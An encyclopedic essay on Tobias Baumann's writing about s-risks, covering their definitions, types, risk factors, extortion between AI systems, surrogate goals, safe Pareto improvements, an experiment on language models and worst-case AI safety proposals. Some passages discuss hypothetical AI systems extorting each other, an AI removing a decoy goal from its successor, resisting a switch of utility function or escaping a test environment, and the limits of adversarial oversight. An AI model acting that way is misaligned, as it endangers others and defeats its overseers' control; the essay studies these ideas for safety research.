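# Reducing Risks of Future Suffering: Tobias Baumann's blog on s-risks

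## The blog, its author and what it means by an s-risk

*Reducing Risks of Future Suffering* is a blog by the researcher Tobias Baumann about how the future could come to contain suffering on an astronomical scale, and what people alive now could do about it. Baumann calls the possibility of such a future an s-risk, short for suffering risk. Most of his English essays on the blog date from 2017 to 2020. They are conceptual and contain almost no data. Nobody has observed an s-risk, so Baumann sorts scenarios, looks for historical parallels and asks which conditions would make matters worse.

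The essays draw on two moral ideas. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give special priority to preventing suffering, above all severe suffering. People usually associate it with negative utilitarianism, on which the only aim is to minimize suffering, but Baumann has complained that this association hides how broad the family is. Some suffering-focused views also value other things or do not judge acts by their outcomes alone. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future should be a main priority. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) combines the two with a third idea, that the best way to reduce future suffering is to concentrate on the worst cases.

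### The blog and the organisations around it

The blog's first post on s-risks was Baumann's introduction to the subject, published on 15 August 2017. An FAQ followed on 13 September, and a post on AI safety work aimed at the worst outcomes appeared three days later. Several essays about threats appeared in 2017 and 2018. One of them proposes surrogate goals, which are decoys that would draw threats away from what an agent really cares about. Baumann published his typology of s-risks on 21 December 2018 and his essay on risk factors on 13 February 2019.

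After that, many of the posts were translations. A Spanish version of the introduction came out in March 2019, followed by Spanish versions of the FAQ in January 2020 and the risk factors essay that May. In *Thoughts on patient philanthropy*, Baumann (2020) asked whether donors should invest their money and spend it later. That essay, dated 8 September 2020, is the last one in English. The blog's index lists only two newer posts, both in Spanish and about animal suffering.

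Baumann encountered suffering-focused ideas early, among German-speaking members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Their research group was the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk. According to the Center's *Transparency* page, volunteers started the group in July 2013, it ran for years as a project of a Swiss charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation, and its operations moved to an independent British charity at the end of 2021. The blog never belonged to the institute, and in 2017 Baumann was in close contact with its staff but did not work there. The institute did repost several of his essays, including *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* in 2018, as well as work from his second site, on cause prioritisation, such as *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*. By December 2021 he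 was one of the Center's five trustees.

In 2020 Baumann and the writer Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering. Baumann has also worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital and as a researcher on cooperative AI at University College London, according to the Center's *Team* page. The Center's website now carries revised versions of the introduction, the FAQ and the typology.

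Baumann's book, *Avoiding the Worst*, came out on 4 November 2022. Its eleven short chapters, which are free to read, cover what s-risks are, whether to focus on them and how to reduce them. The chapters on types of s-risk and on risk factors cover the same material as the blog essays. Baumann wrote the book mainly for longtermists within effective altruism, on the grounds that no single comprehensive introduction existed. Mat Rozas, who had earlier translated the risk factors essay for the blog, reviewed the book in the journal *Eidos* (Rozas, 2023).

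The Center for Reducing Suffering is still small. At the end of 2025 it had seven people, many of them part-time, and a yearly budget that had historically been around $125,000 (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). It expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026. All of its money comes from individual donors (Center for Reducing Suffering, *CRS Fundraiser 2025*, 2025). Besides research, it runs an introductory fellowship on s-risks. By late 2026 it put its size at about three full-time posts, in news posted alongside its *Essay contest*. It was trying to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers on the governance of AI or of space, and it planned to open a working group on s-risks and AI governance in January.

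Baumann now writes little for the Center for Reducing Suffering's blog. The list of posts under the Center's *How can we best reduce suffering?* includes two by him: one from December 2025, which reintroduces the idea of a future moral catastrophe, and one from 6 November 2026, which breaks the Center's guiding question into smaller ones. David Veldran, a doctoral student in philosophy, posts most of the rest.

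### Two definitions

Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, gives two definitions of an s-risk that are not equivalent. The opening answer defines it as a risk of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where significant means "significant relative to expected future suffering". He takes this definition from an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. Further down the page, where he compares s-risks with existential risks, he defines an s-risk as an event that would cause astronomical amounts of suffering, far more than has occurred in Earth's whole history. In 2017 the opening answer also used this comparison with Earth's past, but the newer wording has since replaced it there.

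The comparison with the past sets a fixed threshold, which is enormous by present standards but could be low for a civilisation spread over many star systems. Suppose such a civilisation held a million times as many sentient lives as Earth has ever held, and the average life there contained a thousandth as much suffering as the average life here. The total would be a thousand times all the suffering in Earth's history, so it would count as an s-risk even if nearly everyone in that civilisation lived very well.

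When s-risks are defined by comparison to expected future suffering, the threshold depends on the forecast. Expected suffering is an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability, so someone who forecasts a vast and troubled future will set a higher threshold than someone who forecasts a quiet one. This wording is closer to what people choosing priorities want to know, which is whether an event makes up a meaningful share of all the suffering there is to prevent. But two people with different forecasts can disagree about whether the same event is an s-risk. Someone who expected humanity to die out within a century would have a small expected total, so only the word "cosmically" would keep quite ordinary disasters from counting as s-risks.

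Neither wording accounts for differences in severity. When a reader raised this, Baumann agreed that s-risks can differ in severity by many orders of magnitude and that a threshold hides this. He knew of no clear fix, but thought the phrase "reducing future suffering" might convey the variation better than "s-risk". The essays mostly use the comparison to suffering up to now, which is good enough for sorting scenarios.

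S-risks overlap with existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as risks that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. In his FAQ, Baumann writes that an AI system beyond anyone's control could be both kinds of catastrophe, while an empty universe would be an existential catastrophe without suffering. A flourishing civilisation would be an s-risk but not an existential one if its computers relied on "suffering subroutines", processes similar enough to those that produce pain in a brain to be painful themselves. Baumann also allows that humanity's "potential" could mean a future free of severe suffering, in which case every s-risk would be existential by definition.

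### Factory farming as a precedent

Baumann considers industrial animal farming the nearest thing in history to an s-risk. Baumann (2017) points out that it grew out of economic incentives and technical feasibility. Most people who eat meat do not want animals to suffer; they want cheap, tasty food, and the most efficient way to produce it makes the animals miserable. He concludes that technological capacity and indifference can cause suffering on a huge scale even without malice.

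Yet factory farming is not an s-risk, solely because of its scale. Baumann says in a footnote to the typology that an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude, and factory farming is part of current suffering.

The precedent is good evidence that the mechanism is real, but one case doesn't show much about how often it will operate. Baumann himself mentions that cultured meat could make conventional animal farming obsolete, and technology would then also have ended a harm that it had multiplied.

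### Three types of s-risk

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, sorts the possibilities by what brings the suffering about.

Incidental s-risks arise when the efficient way to reach some other aim causes a great deal of suffering, and the agent pursuing that aim either does not care or would prefer a painless method but will not give up efficiency for one. One of Baumann's examples starts from the fact that animals evolved to feel pain, which suggests that learning may work better with negative reward signals than without them. A future economy might therefore run huge numbers of artificial learners trained partly by something like punishment, and if those learners were complex enough to suffer, the total suffering could be astronomical. The economics are plausible, but whether such systems could suffer is an open question, and the step from animal pain to negative reward in a machine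 rests on an analogy.

In agential s-risks, somebody wants to do harm. The motive may be sadism, hatred of an outgroup or revenge. Harm can also be a means of coercion, as when one side in a war threatens to do something terrible unless the other gives way. The plainest example of an agential s-risk is a cruel dictator with far more advanced technology than any twentieth-century dictator had. Baumann and Althaus wrote a separate study of malevolent leaders, meaning people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits, and of how to keep them from power. Baumann has called it his most-upvoted post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

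Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals go hungry, fall ill and get eaten, and they make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth. If life like this were common on many planets, that would be a natural s-risk. The category depends on who causes the suffering, so if humans carried wildlife to other planets while making them habitable, Baumann would class the result as incidental, even if the animals suffered in the same way.

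Baumann worries least about natural s-risks. Humanity has seen no sign of alien life, so the evidence does not suggest that wild animal suffering is widespread in the universe, and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of astronomical suffering to arise. The first reason is rather weak. The absence of signs is some evidence against civilisations that send signals or build on a large scale, but much weaker evidence against planets full of small animals, which nobody could detect from Earth at any great distance. However, he also sets aside suffering that nobody can influence, such as suffering in regions too far away to reach, and this excludes much of the suffering that could exist undetected.

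Baumann describes all of these scenarios as guesses, meant as illustrations, and adds that together they might account for only a small fraction of s-risks. The rest would be things nobody has thought of, just as a scholar in the Middle Ages could not have foreseen the atomic bomb. He keeps each example short because people tend to treat whatever comes to mind easily as typical, a tendency called availability bias. A long, vivid story about one dystopia would make it seem far more probable than the many dull or unimagined ones. If s-risks come from many sources, a research field built around a few memorable scenarios would prepare for the wrong things.

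The classification does not depend on the examples, because even an unforeseen s-risk would have to fall into one of three types: someone intends the suffering, agents cause it without intending it, or no powerful agent is involved. That may be why the classification has lasted. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses the same three types. The classification does not establish which type is the largest, and Baumann leaves that question to further research.

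### Risk factors

Since single scenarios are this speculative, it makes sense to look for conditions that would make many of them more likely or more severe. Baumann calls these conditions risk factors, a term he borrows from disaster prevention. Bad governance, for example, does not cause an earthquake, but it increases the damage by hampering the response. He names four risk factors for s-risks in an essay that also ran on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog as *Risk factors for s-risks*.

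Advanced technology comes first, because without it civilisation probably lacks the capacity to create astronomical suffering. Space colonisation matters most here, since it could multiply the number of sentient beings. Some inventions, such as simulations detailed enough to contain minds, might also make suffering much easier to produce. Baumann concludes that technology raises the stakes, not that it is bad. He adds in a footnote that the order in which inventions arrive matters less for s-risks than for existential risks. S-risks depend on the state civilisation settles into once it has every possible technology, whereas an existential catastrophe can happen before then.

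A second factor is the lack of any effort at prevention. Baumann thinks most s-risks are avoidable in principle if enough people want to avoid them, but he sees three reasons people might not try. First, they may be unaware of the danger. Societies usually deal with problems as they arise, and it may be too late to prevent some s-risks once the suffering starts. Second, competition may put cautious actors at a disadvantage, as in an arms race where whoever stops to add safety measures falls behind. Third, the powerful may know about the danger and not care, especially when the victims are animals or artificial minds. Baumann cautions that more compassion should reduce incidental and natural s-risks but could increase agential ones. He does not explain why, but presumably a threat to make others suffer works only against someone who cares about their suffering.

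Another risk factor is weak security and law enforcement. Some people will want to harm others, and a society that cannot stop them is in danger even if its laws are good. Baumann especially doubts that anyone could adequately police powerful autonomous AI agents once they are widespread. This factor would no longer apply if a single agent came to control everything, which he thinks is possible but not something to count on.

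Baumann thinks that technology favouring attack and technology favouring defence are both dangerous when it comes to s-risks, and that defence may be the bigger concern. Strategists usually worry about technology that favours attack, because a country that can safely strike first has a reason to do so. But if no one can successfully attack an actor, no one can deter it from what it does at home. A future of well-defended territories might have no invasions but leave each ruler free to fill their own territory with suffering. Baumann finds such a future fairly plausible, because the distances between galaxies could make attack very hard.

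The argument about deterrence holds as far as it goes, because impregnable borders do remove one check on cruelty behind them. The ranking of defence above offence is a guess, as he acknowledges with "may". It depends on outsiders caring enough about the victims to step in if they could. He also leaves out that parties who cannot hurt each other have less scope for the escalating wars he counts among the routes to an s-risk.

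The last factor is polarised values. When factions have little in common and don't understand each other, the strong can ignore the moral concerns of the weak, including any concern about suffering. Compromise becomes harder, so the factions may never adopt even easy measures to avoid suffering. Conflicts are more likely to escalate, and a wide spread of values makes it more likely that some actors hold vicious ones. Baumann notes that differences in values don't have to lead to these problems, because people with very different values can still tolerate each other.

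He worries most about a world in which several factors come together. He guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because the rest of society can compensate for a single failure. Where politics produces fair compromises, even a low level of concern for suffering could achieve a lot. Enforcing a few basic rules, such as a ban on deliberate harm and on threats of it, might prevent the worst even among people who share no values. And if many influential people are working to avert s-risks, they will probably find a way even when circumstances are otherwise bad.

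Baumann has no model behind the number, but a toy calculation shows roughly what it requires. Suppose each factor multiplies expected suffering by the same amount. If each one doubles it, a world with one factor has twice the baseline and a world with all four has sixteen times the baseline, making it eight times as bad as the world with one. If each factor increases suffering by only half, the ratio drops to about 3.4 and the guess fails. For the guess to hold, each factor must increase suffering by nearly 60 per cent.

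The four are not interchangeable, though. Baumann himself says that a world without advanced technology can hold only a limited amount of suffering, however polarised or lawless it is. Compared with such a world, "more than four times as bad" is true but hardly informative. The guess is informative only when the comparison is with a world that already has the technology and is otherwise in good order. It is then a claim about how far sound institutions and a modest amount of concern can restrain great power, and his reasons for it are plausible but untested.

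## Threats between AI systems and the idea of surrogate goals

In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann ranks threats among the most plausible ways an s-risk could arise. They can lead to agential s-risks without any cruelty, since the threatener may only want money or territory. AI systems may one day control large resources, which would give other AI systems a reason to extort them. If the target has learned what people value, the most effective threat might be to do whatever people would find worst.

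### When extortion pays

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

The letter a stands for the outcome in which Bob pays, b for the one in which nothing happens, and c for the one in which Bob refuses and Alice presses the button. Subscript 1 refers to Alice and 2 to Bob. Alice ends up with a₁ = 11,000, b₁ = 10,000 or c₁ = 9,500, and Bob with a₂ = 9,000, b₂ = 10,000 or c₂ = 0. Baumann builds three ratios from these numbers and expects extortion to work well only if all three favour the threatener. The last column of the table adds a counterthreat by Bob from a companion essay, *Factors of extortion scenarios*.

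| Ratio | What it compares | Favours Alice if | Alice's threat alone | With Bob's counterthreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ = (a₁ − b₁) / (b₁ − c₁) | Alice's gain if Bob pays, against her loss if she carries out the threat | above 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| r₂ = (b₂ − a₂) / (a₂ − c₂) | Bob's cost of paying, against the further loss he avoids by paying | below 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| t = (b₂ − c₂) / (b₁ − c₁) | Harm to Bob, against cost to Alice | above 1 | 20 | 4.4 |

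Bob's counterthreat is a button of his own that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, pressing hers would cost her $2,500 and him $11,000 (Baumann lets Bob go into debt).

The value of r₁ determines how confident Alice has to be that Bob will give in, though Baumann does not work this out. Suppose she has bound herself to press the button if Bob refuses, and Bob gives in with probability p. She gains $1,000 if he gives in and loses $500 if he refuses, so she comes out ahead on average if p is above 1/3. After the counterthreat she stands to lose $2,500, and p has to be above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. In general, p has to be above 1/(1 + r₁), so Baumann's cutoff of r₁ = 1 corresponds to p = 1/2. The counterthreat protects Bob only if Alice believes he would carry it out. It does not make him more willing to refuse, because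 he has more to lose than before, and r₂ even shifts slightly in Alice's favour.

The ratio t is the weakest part of the model. The other two ratios compare one person's gain with the same person's loss, whereas t compares harm to Bob with cost to Alice, and two agents' utilities have no common unit. Here both are measured in dollars, but t is then redundant, because when Alice receives exactly what Bob pays, t equals r₁(1 + 1/r₂), which is above 2 whenever the other two conditions hold.

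### Extortion, trade and retaliation

Extortion looks like haggling if we consider only the payoffs. Alice and Bob are negotiating a price for leaving the button alone, and any deal is better for both than the worst case. Baumann distinguishes extortion from trade by comparing each with a default, roughly what each agent would do if it were just pursuing its own aims. Trade makes both sides better off than the default. An extortionist threatens to make the other side worse off than the default unless that side hands something over, and usually gains nothing from carrying out the threat. Retaliation also hurts both sides, but only in response to something harmful or uncooperative.

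He admits that the default is vague. If the default is what a pure egoist would do, a law that punishes people for not helping in an emergency is technically extortion, yet hardly anyone objects to it. He thinks people condemn extortion but accept proportionate retaliation for a practical reason: extortion leaves most agents worse off, while they benefit when cheats expect a response. Paying an extortionist also attracts more extortionists, whereas striking a good bargain attracts more trade, so paying the $1,000 could end up costing Bob much more.

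Very capable AI systems might still threaten each other even if each could predict the other perfectly. If Alice foresees that Bob will refuse, she has no reason to threaten him. But it is just as consistent with perfect prediction that Alice visibly commits to pressing the button, and Bob foresees this and pays. When only one side predicts well, Baumann reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, since it can make a commitment that the better predictor will see and has to work around. A reader of his research priorities added that an agent could refuse to look at the other's code, and so credibly commit to threatening no matter what the other has decided. If the other also refuses to look and commits to never paying, the threat gets carried out.

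### The platinum sphere

Surrogate goals are meant for cases where threats happen anyway. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann swaps the roles, so that Alice is now the potential victim and Bob might threaten to kill her. Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive. She gives herself the additional goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. Her utility function U becomes U + V, where V represents how much she minds the sphere. If V has enough weight, Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening her life. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the sphere exists but Alice is still alive.

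A person with a surrogate goal may still give in to a threat. Her new values make the sphere dreadful, and Baumann wants her to respond to a threat to create it just as she would have responded to a death threat. Surrogate goals therefore do not prevent the loss of resources, which an extortionist can still use to become powerful. Surrogate goals only remove the harm done when a threat fails and the extortionist carries it out, which is where the astronomical suffering would come from.

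Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on game theory and AI, suggested the idea of surrogate goals to Baumann in a conversation. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld had proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name and was the first to publish the idea. Sources date Baumann's essay to 2017 or February 2018. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives December 2017, and February 2018 is probably the date of the Center on Long-Term Risk's repost.

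Baumann says that to work, a surrogate goal must not interfere with Alice's other goals when nobody is threatening her. Spheres of that exact size hardly ever occur, so she can normally ignore them. A neater version would take effect only when someone makes a threat, but she would need a reliable way to tell threats from offers of trade.

The surrogate goal also has to be separate from her original goal. If she chose "prevent murder", a death threat would target both. Even if the two goals are unrelated, Bob might threaten both to raise the stakes. Baumann suggests making the sphere worse in her eyes the larger it is, without limit, so that Bob can raise the stakes by threatening a bigger sphere instead.

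The surrogate goal also has to be credible to Bob. If he thinks it is a ruse, he will threaten Alice's life as before. She still cares about her life, so she is no worse off than if she had done nothing. Once she has adopted the new goal, however, she has a reason not to mention spheres, since talking about them invites threats, so she should announce the change before she makes it. Credibility might be easier for AI systems to establish, because a threatener could verify the change by running a faithful simulation, or developers could build the surrogate goal in from the start.

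Finally, the change should be neutral towards the threatener. If the change made threats against Alice less profitable, threateners would have a reason to punish her for it, and they would target her life because she does not yet care about spheres when she decides. If it made threats more profitable, it would encourage extortion. Neutrality is hard to maintain as circumstances change, since better mining could make platinum cheap and new industrial uses could make it scarce.

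Surrogate goals are also harder to use when a threat affects several people. A threat to Alice's life also frightens her relatives. If each of them picked a different surrogate goal, Bob might threaten her life again because that puts pressure on the whole family at once. Baumann concludes that everyone would need a shared scheme that gives similar surrogates to similar goals, and he doesn't know how agents would agree on one.

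### Obstacles

Baumann himself raised further problems in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, including private information. Bob knows better than Alice what it would take to carry out each threat, and if the threat involving the sphere would take more than she supposes, he will threaten her life instead. She can guard against this by making the sphere a more attractive target, but that weakens her bargaining position. If both sides knew everything, making it very slightly more attractive would be enough.

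Another problem is that credibility and non-interference conflict. Observers learn what agents value mostly by watching what they do. People who constantly avoid danger give plenty of evidence that they want to live, but someone with a well-designed surrogate goal does nothing about it, so observers get no such evidence that the goal is real. Alice could spend some money on preventing spheres to show that she cares about them, but this would be a waste by her original values. Baumann hopes that AI systems with transparent goals could avoid this trade-off.

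Observers also judge individuals by the population they belong to. In a fistfight, your opponent assumes that a punch in the face will hurt you because it hurts everyone. He will not believe you if you say you would much rather take the punch than a light tap on the chest. A large part of the population might have to adopt the same surrogate goal before anyone took it seriously, and Baumann thinks this may partly explain why surrogate goals are rare among humans.

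The same example shows the problem of side effects, since a punch can knock you out and end the fight but a tap on the chest can't. Better transparency would ease the other obstacles but not this one, because the attacker gets something from the real harm besides leverage.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, had independently considered a similar device and rejected it. His decoy was a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it, which an AI would treat as the worst thing that could exist. He was worried about extortion and about an error that flips the sign of the AI's goals, so that it maximizes what it should prevent. He objected that the AI would notice that such papers are a danger only because it disvalues them, and would then have a reason to leave that goal out of its successor. In Baumann's terms, Alice would delete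 V or add another surrogate to protect herself from threats against the sphere.

Yudkowsky also suggested fixing this by choosing an event that would occasionally happen anyway and is easy to prevent. Deleting the goal would then no longer stop the event from happening. This gives up a little non-interference, since the AI has to spend some effort on prevention.

Baumann replied that Alice could commit to leaving her new values alone, for instance by treating their preservation as a goal in itself. He also thought the problem might not arise for agents that use updateless decision theory, which choose the best overall policy in advance and stick to it. Such an agent could treat threats against the sphere as serious without changing its goals. A commenter on the essay objected that an agent banned from editing one goal could still change how it makes decisions about extortion, or even end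 its own existence. The problem may be solvable, but a rule against changing V is not enough by itself.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later turned the idea into a formal theory of safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off, although in this literature the term also covers outcomes that are equally good. In their 2022 paper, people have representatives, such as AI systems, play a game for them, and cannot predict how the representatives will play. The people look for a substitute game with the same strategic structure, in which every outcome is at least as good for everyone as its counterpart in the original. The improvement is safe because, if the representatives play games of the same structure in the same way, everyone can agree to the substitute without knowing who would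 have won the original.

The theory has since become more general. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a function f that changes the players' programs so that, whatever programs p they start with, each player does at least as well under f(p) as under p. The paper builds such functions by renegotiation, in which the programs bargain as they would have anyway and move to a better outcome only if bargaining breaks down.

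A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 per cent share. The other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, both make the same demands, but when these clash they fall back on a fight without doomsday devices. This outcome is still bad, but both prefer it to one in which the device is used.

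A harder objection is that people may change their behavior once they know that conflict has become less harmful. In a formal version from 2021, bandits hold up a merchant's caravan, which has promised to treat unarmed bandits exactly like armed ones. Against armed bandits, the merchant's payoff is −2 if the caravan resists and 3 if it gives in. Against unarmed bandits, the payoffs are 9 and 4. Once more than half of the bandits come unarmed, the merchant does better by ordering the caravan always to resist, which gives the bandits a reason to go back to real weapons. The order doesn't break the promise, because the caravan still treats both kinds of bandit alike.

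Oesterheld answered that he and Baumann had been aware of this, and he agreed that it matters. If he planned to give an AI a surrogate goal in twenty years, and the plan changed many of his decisions in the meantime, that would be a problem. But he thinks the problem goes away in some situations. An agent that immediately changes its own goals makes all its later decisions with the new goals. Or two parties could send lawyers to negotiate and pay them according to how well they do in the harmless substitute game, so that the lawyers bargain as hard as they would have in the real one. He conceded that a client might still be tempted to hire a more aggressive lawyer.

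This answer shows that the scheme can work, and that a lot depends on timing. The least favourable case is when companies keep choosing and retraining the AI systems that bargain for them, since they can pick a more stubborn one each time. This case seems more realistic for the near future.

The Center's agenda addresses the same problem and distinguishes two conditions. An agent meets the first if it makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the scheme. It meets the second if it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join. For example, an agent that demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded 50 per cent if it had known the other side would not join, meets only the first condition. The Center has not settled whether the second is necessary. If it is, AI systems may need surrogate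 goals before they make any other bargaining commitments.

The Center expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a precaution. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test current models for reasoning that would rule out such options, study what could remove the incentive to cooperate, and prepare to hand some of the research to AI assistants. It has found that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject.

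Oesterheld has also pointed out that an improvement on the default way of playing need not be better than every other strategy the players could choose, so the theory leaves it unclear why they would settle for it. Researchers are still extending the mathematics, in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) and *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (November 2026).

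### A test on language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe to be the first experiment on surrogate goals. They used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned. Someone who would have threatened to spend $100 on negative advertising about a business can then threaten to burn $100 instead. Carrying out either threat costs the threatener the same amount, but burning the money doesn't harm the business.

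The researchers tried four methods. The simplest was to explain surrogate goals in a prompt and instruct the model to adopt this one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training on examples, so that the model would respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. The third used separate prompts to check the text for a threat to burn money, translate any such threat into the ordinary threat it stands for, and generate a response to the translation. Each step ran in a fresh context, so the model generating the response had no information that the real threat was harmless. The fourth method used the same steps, but with a model fine-tuned for the translation.

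For the test, GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, which the researchers filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario also had a version with a threat to burn money and one with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario. They compared how often a model gave in to the ordinary threat before the change with how often it gave in to the burning threat afterwards.

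Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers scored each method by the average squared difference between the two rates, so a score of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about three percentage points. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

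The methods ranked differently on side effects. The researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, to see whether the models would start protecting banknotes needlessly. Under the three-step method, behaviour shifted by at most 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model. The shift was a little over 5 per cent for the simple prompt when the model could reason before answering, about 9 per cent for the fine-tuned models, and more than 10 per cent for the simple prompt without reasoning. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. Overall, the researchers favour the three-step method.

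The researchers partly shaped the models' starting behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the prompts to correct both problems. The results therefore show that a developer can make a model treat two kinds of threat alike, but they are little evidence of how models respond to threats without such intervention. The models are also several generations old, and all the fine-tuning was done on GPT-3.5 in April 2024.

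The experiment had no threatener choosing between an ordinary threat and a harmless one, so it did not test whether surrogate goals deflect threats or whether an opponent would believe in them. The agents were meant to care equally about both threats, so an opponent would have had no positive reason to switch to the harmless one. The scenarios were single encounters in which the model could only give in or refuse. They left out third parties who get involved and victims who can fight back, for example by answering negative advertising with their own campaign. In such cases it is not clear what the matching response to a burning threat would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest letting other agents try to extort the model and measuring how much they gain with each kind of threat.

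## AI safety aimed at the worst outcomes

Surrogate goals are part of what Baumann calls worst-case AI safety, technical work on AI systems that aims to prevent s-risks. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* (Baumann, 2018) sets out two aims. An advanced AI should not create large amounts of suffering as a means to its ends, and conflicts involving AI systems should not escalate into disaster. The second aim requires that other agents have no reason to extort the AI by threatening to create something terrible, and that the AI not make such threats itself, or at least not carry them out.

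The idea comes from Lukas Gloor, whose definition of an s-risk Baumann also borrowed. In *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), Gloor argued that avoiding the worst outcomes might be much easier than getting everything right.

Most AI safety research aims at alignment, which means making a system reliably pursue the goals or values its designers intend. Baumann thinks this may not be enough, because a system can do exactly what its designers want and still cause an s-risk. In Gloor's examples, the designers might not care about minds unlike their own, might want to punish people they hate, or might give every living person a galaxy to rule without laws. Later writers have also worried about AI that people can control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, although they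 consider misaligned AI a catastrophic risk too. According to *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, alignment with today's values could make society's neglect of suffering permanent.

Worst-case AI safety also overlaps with fail-safe design, which limits the damage if alignment fails. But a surrogate goal in an aligned AI acts as a decoy to protect it from other agents, not as a fail-safe. Baumann uses "worst-case AI safety" only for technical measures, though he doubts that they are clearly more valuable than alternatives such as international cooperation or efforts to improve people's values.

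### The proposals of September 2017

Baumann (2017) had already collected some concrete ideas, most of them other people's, in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*. He warned that many, perhaps all, might prove infeasible, since nobody knew when advanced AI would arrive, how quickly it would develop or how it would work. Some would constrain or shut down a misbehaving AI, but Baumann did not expect these to be reliable against a much more intelligent system.

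Oesterheld proposed giving an AI a backup utility function. A utility function assigns a value to every outcome, and the AI would switch to a second, more cautious one if the first failed. The backup might make the AI risk-averse, for example, so that it would rather compromise than fight. Combining both in a single conditional function could remove the AI's incentive to resist the switch. But someone would have to define failure in a way the AI could test, and find a simple goal that reliably avoids s-risks. The proposal also assumes that the AI maximizes an explicit utility function, which today's language models don't have.

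A benign test environment would give an AI a simple goal, so that if it escaped it would at least not cause astronomical suffering. Gloor had suggested a similar "dummy goal" that is easy to program but hard enough to pursue that researchers could use it to measure progress. The environment has to be complex enough for researchers to see what the AI can do. Baumann also suggested that the AI should not model other minds during tests, because a detailed model of a mind might itself suffer and because extortion depends on understanding the victim. Language models can hardly avoid modeling other minds, because they learn from text that people wrote, much of it about other people.

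The adversarial proposals build on work by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In one version, a capable AI searches for situations in which a new AI might cause an s-risk. Developers use any it finds in the next round of training, and finding none is some evidence of safety. In the other version, one team of AI systems tries to persuade a human judge to accept a plan, a second team looks for flaws, and a third argues only that the plan would lead to an s-risk. Baumann notes that the search works best if the searcher is more capable than the system it examines. The most capable AI most needs checking, but there is no more capable AI to examine it. The debate depends on the judge being able to tell a real s-risk from a persuasive but false claim of one.

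All of this would be easier if a machine could recognise suffering. Baumann wanted a technical definition to replace phrases like "a conscious experience of subjectively negative valence", and an equally precise way to tell extortion from trade. In the meantime, researchers could test how well existing software detects suffering in pictures or text. He mentioned a system from Cambridge that estimates how much pain sheep are in. Vets can check the signs of pain in sheep, but an artificial mind might suffer without showing it, or might produce the words for pain without feeling any.

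### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Baumann's case for this work follows the three criteria that effective altruists commonly use to compare causes. Importance depends first on whether advanced AI will transform the long-term future. If it will, he thinks the choice between worst-case safety and alignment is mainly a moral one. He expects people who prioritise preventing severe suffering to favour worst-case safety, and people who care a lot about reaching a utopia to usually favour alignment. But the choice is also partly empirical, because even someone who cares only about suffering needs to know how much of the risk depends on the technical design of AI systems, and Baumann gives no estimate of this.

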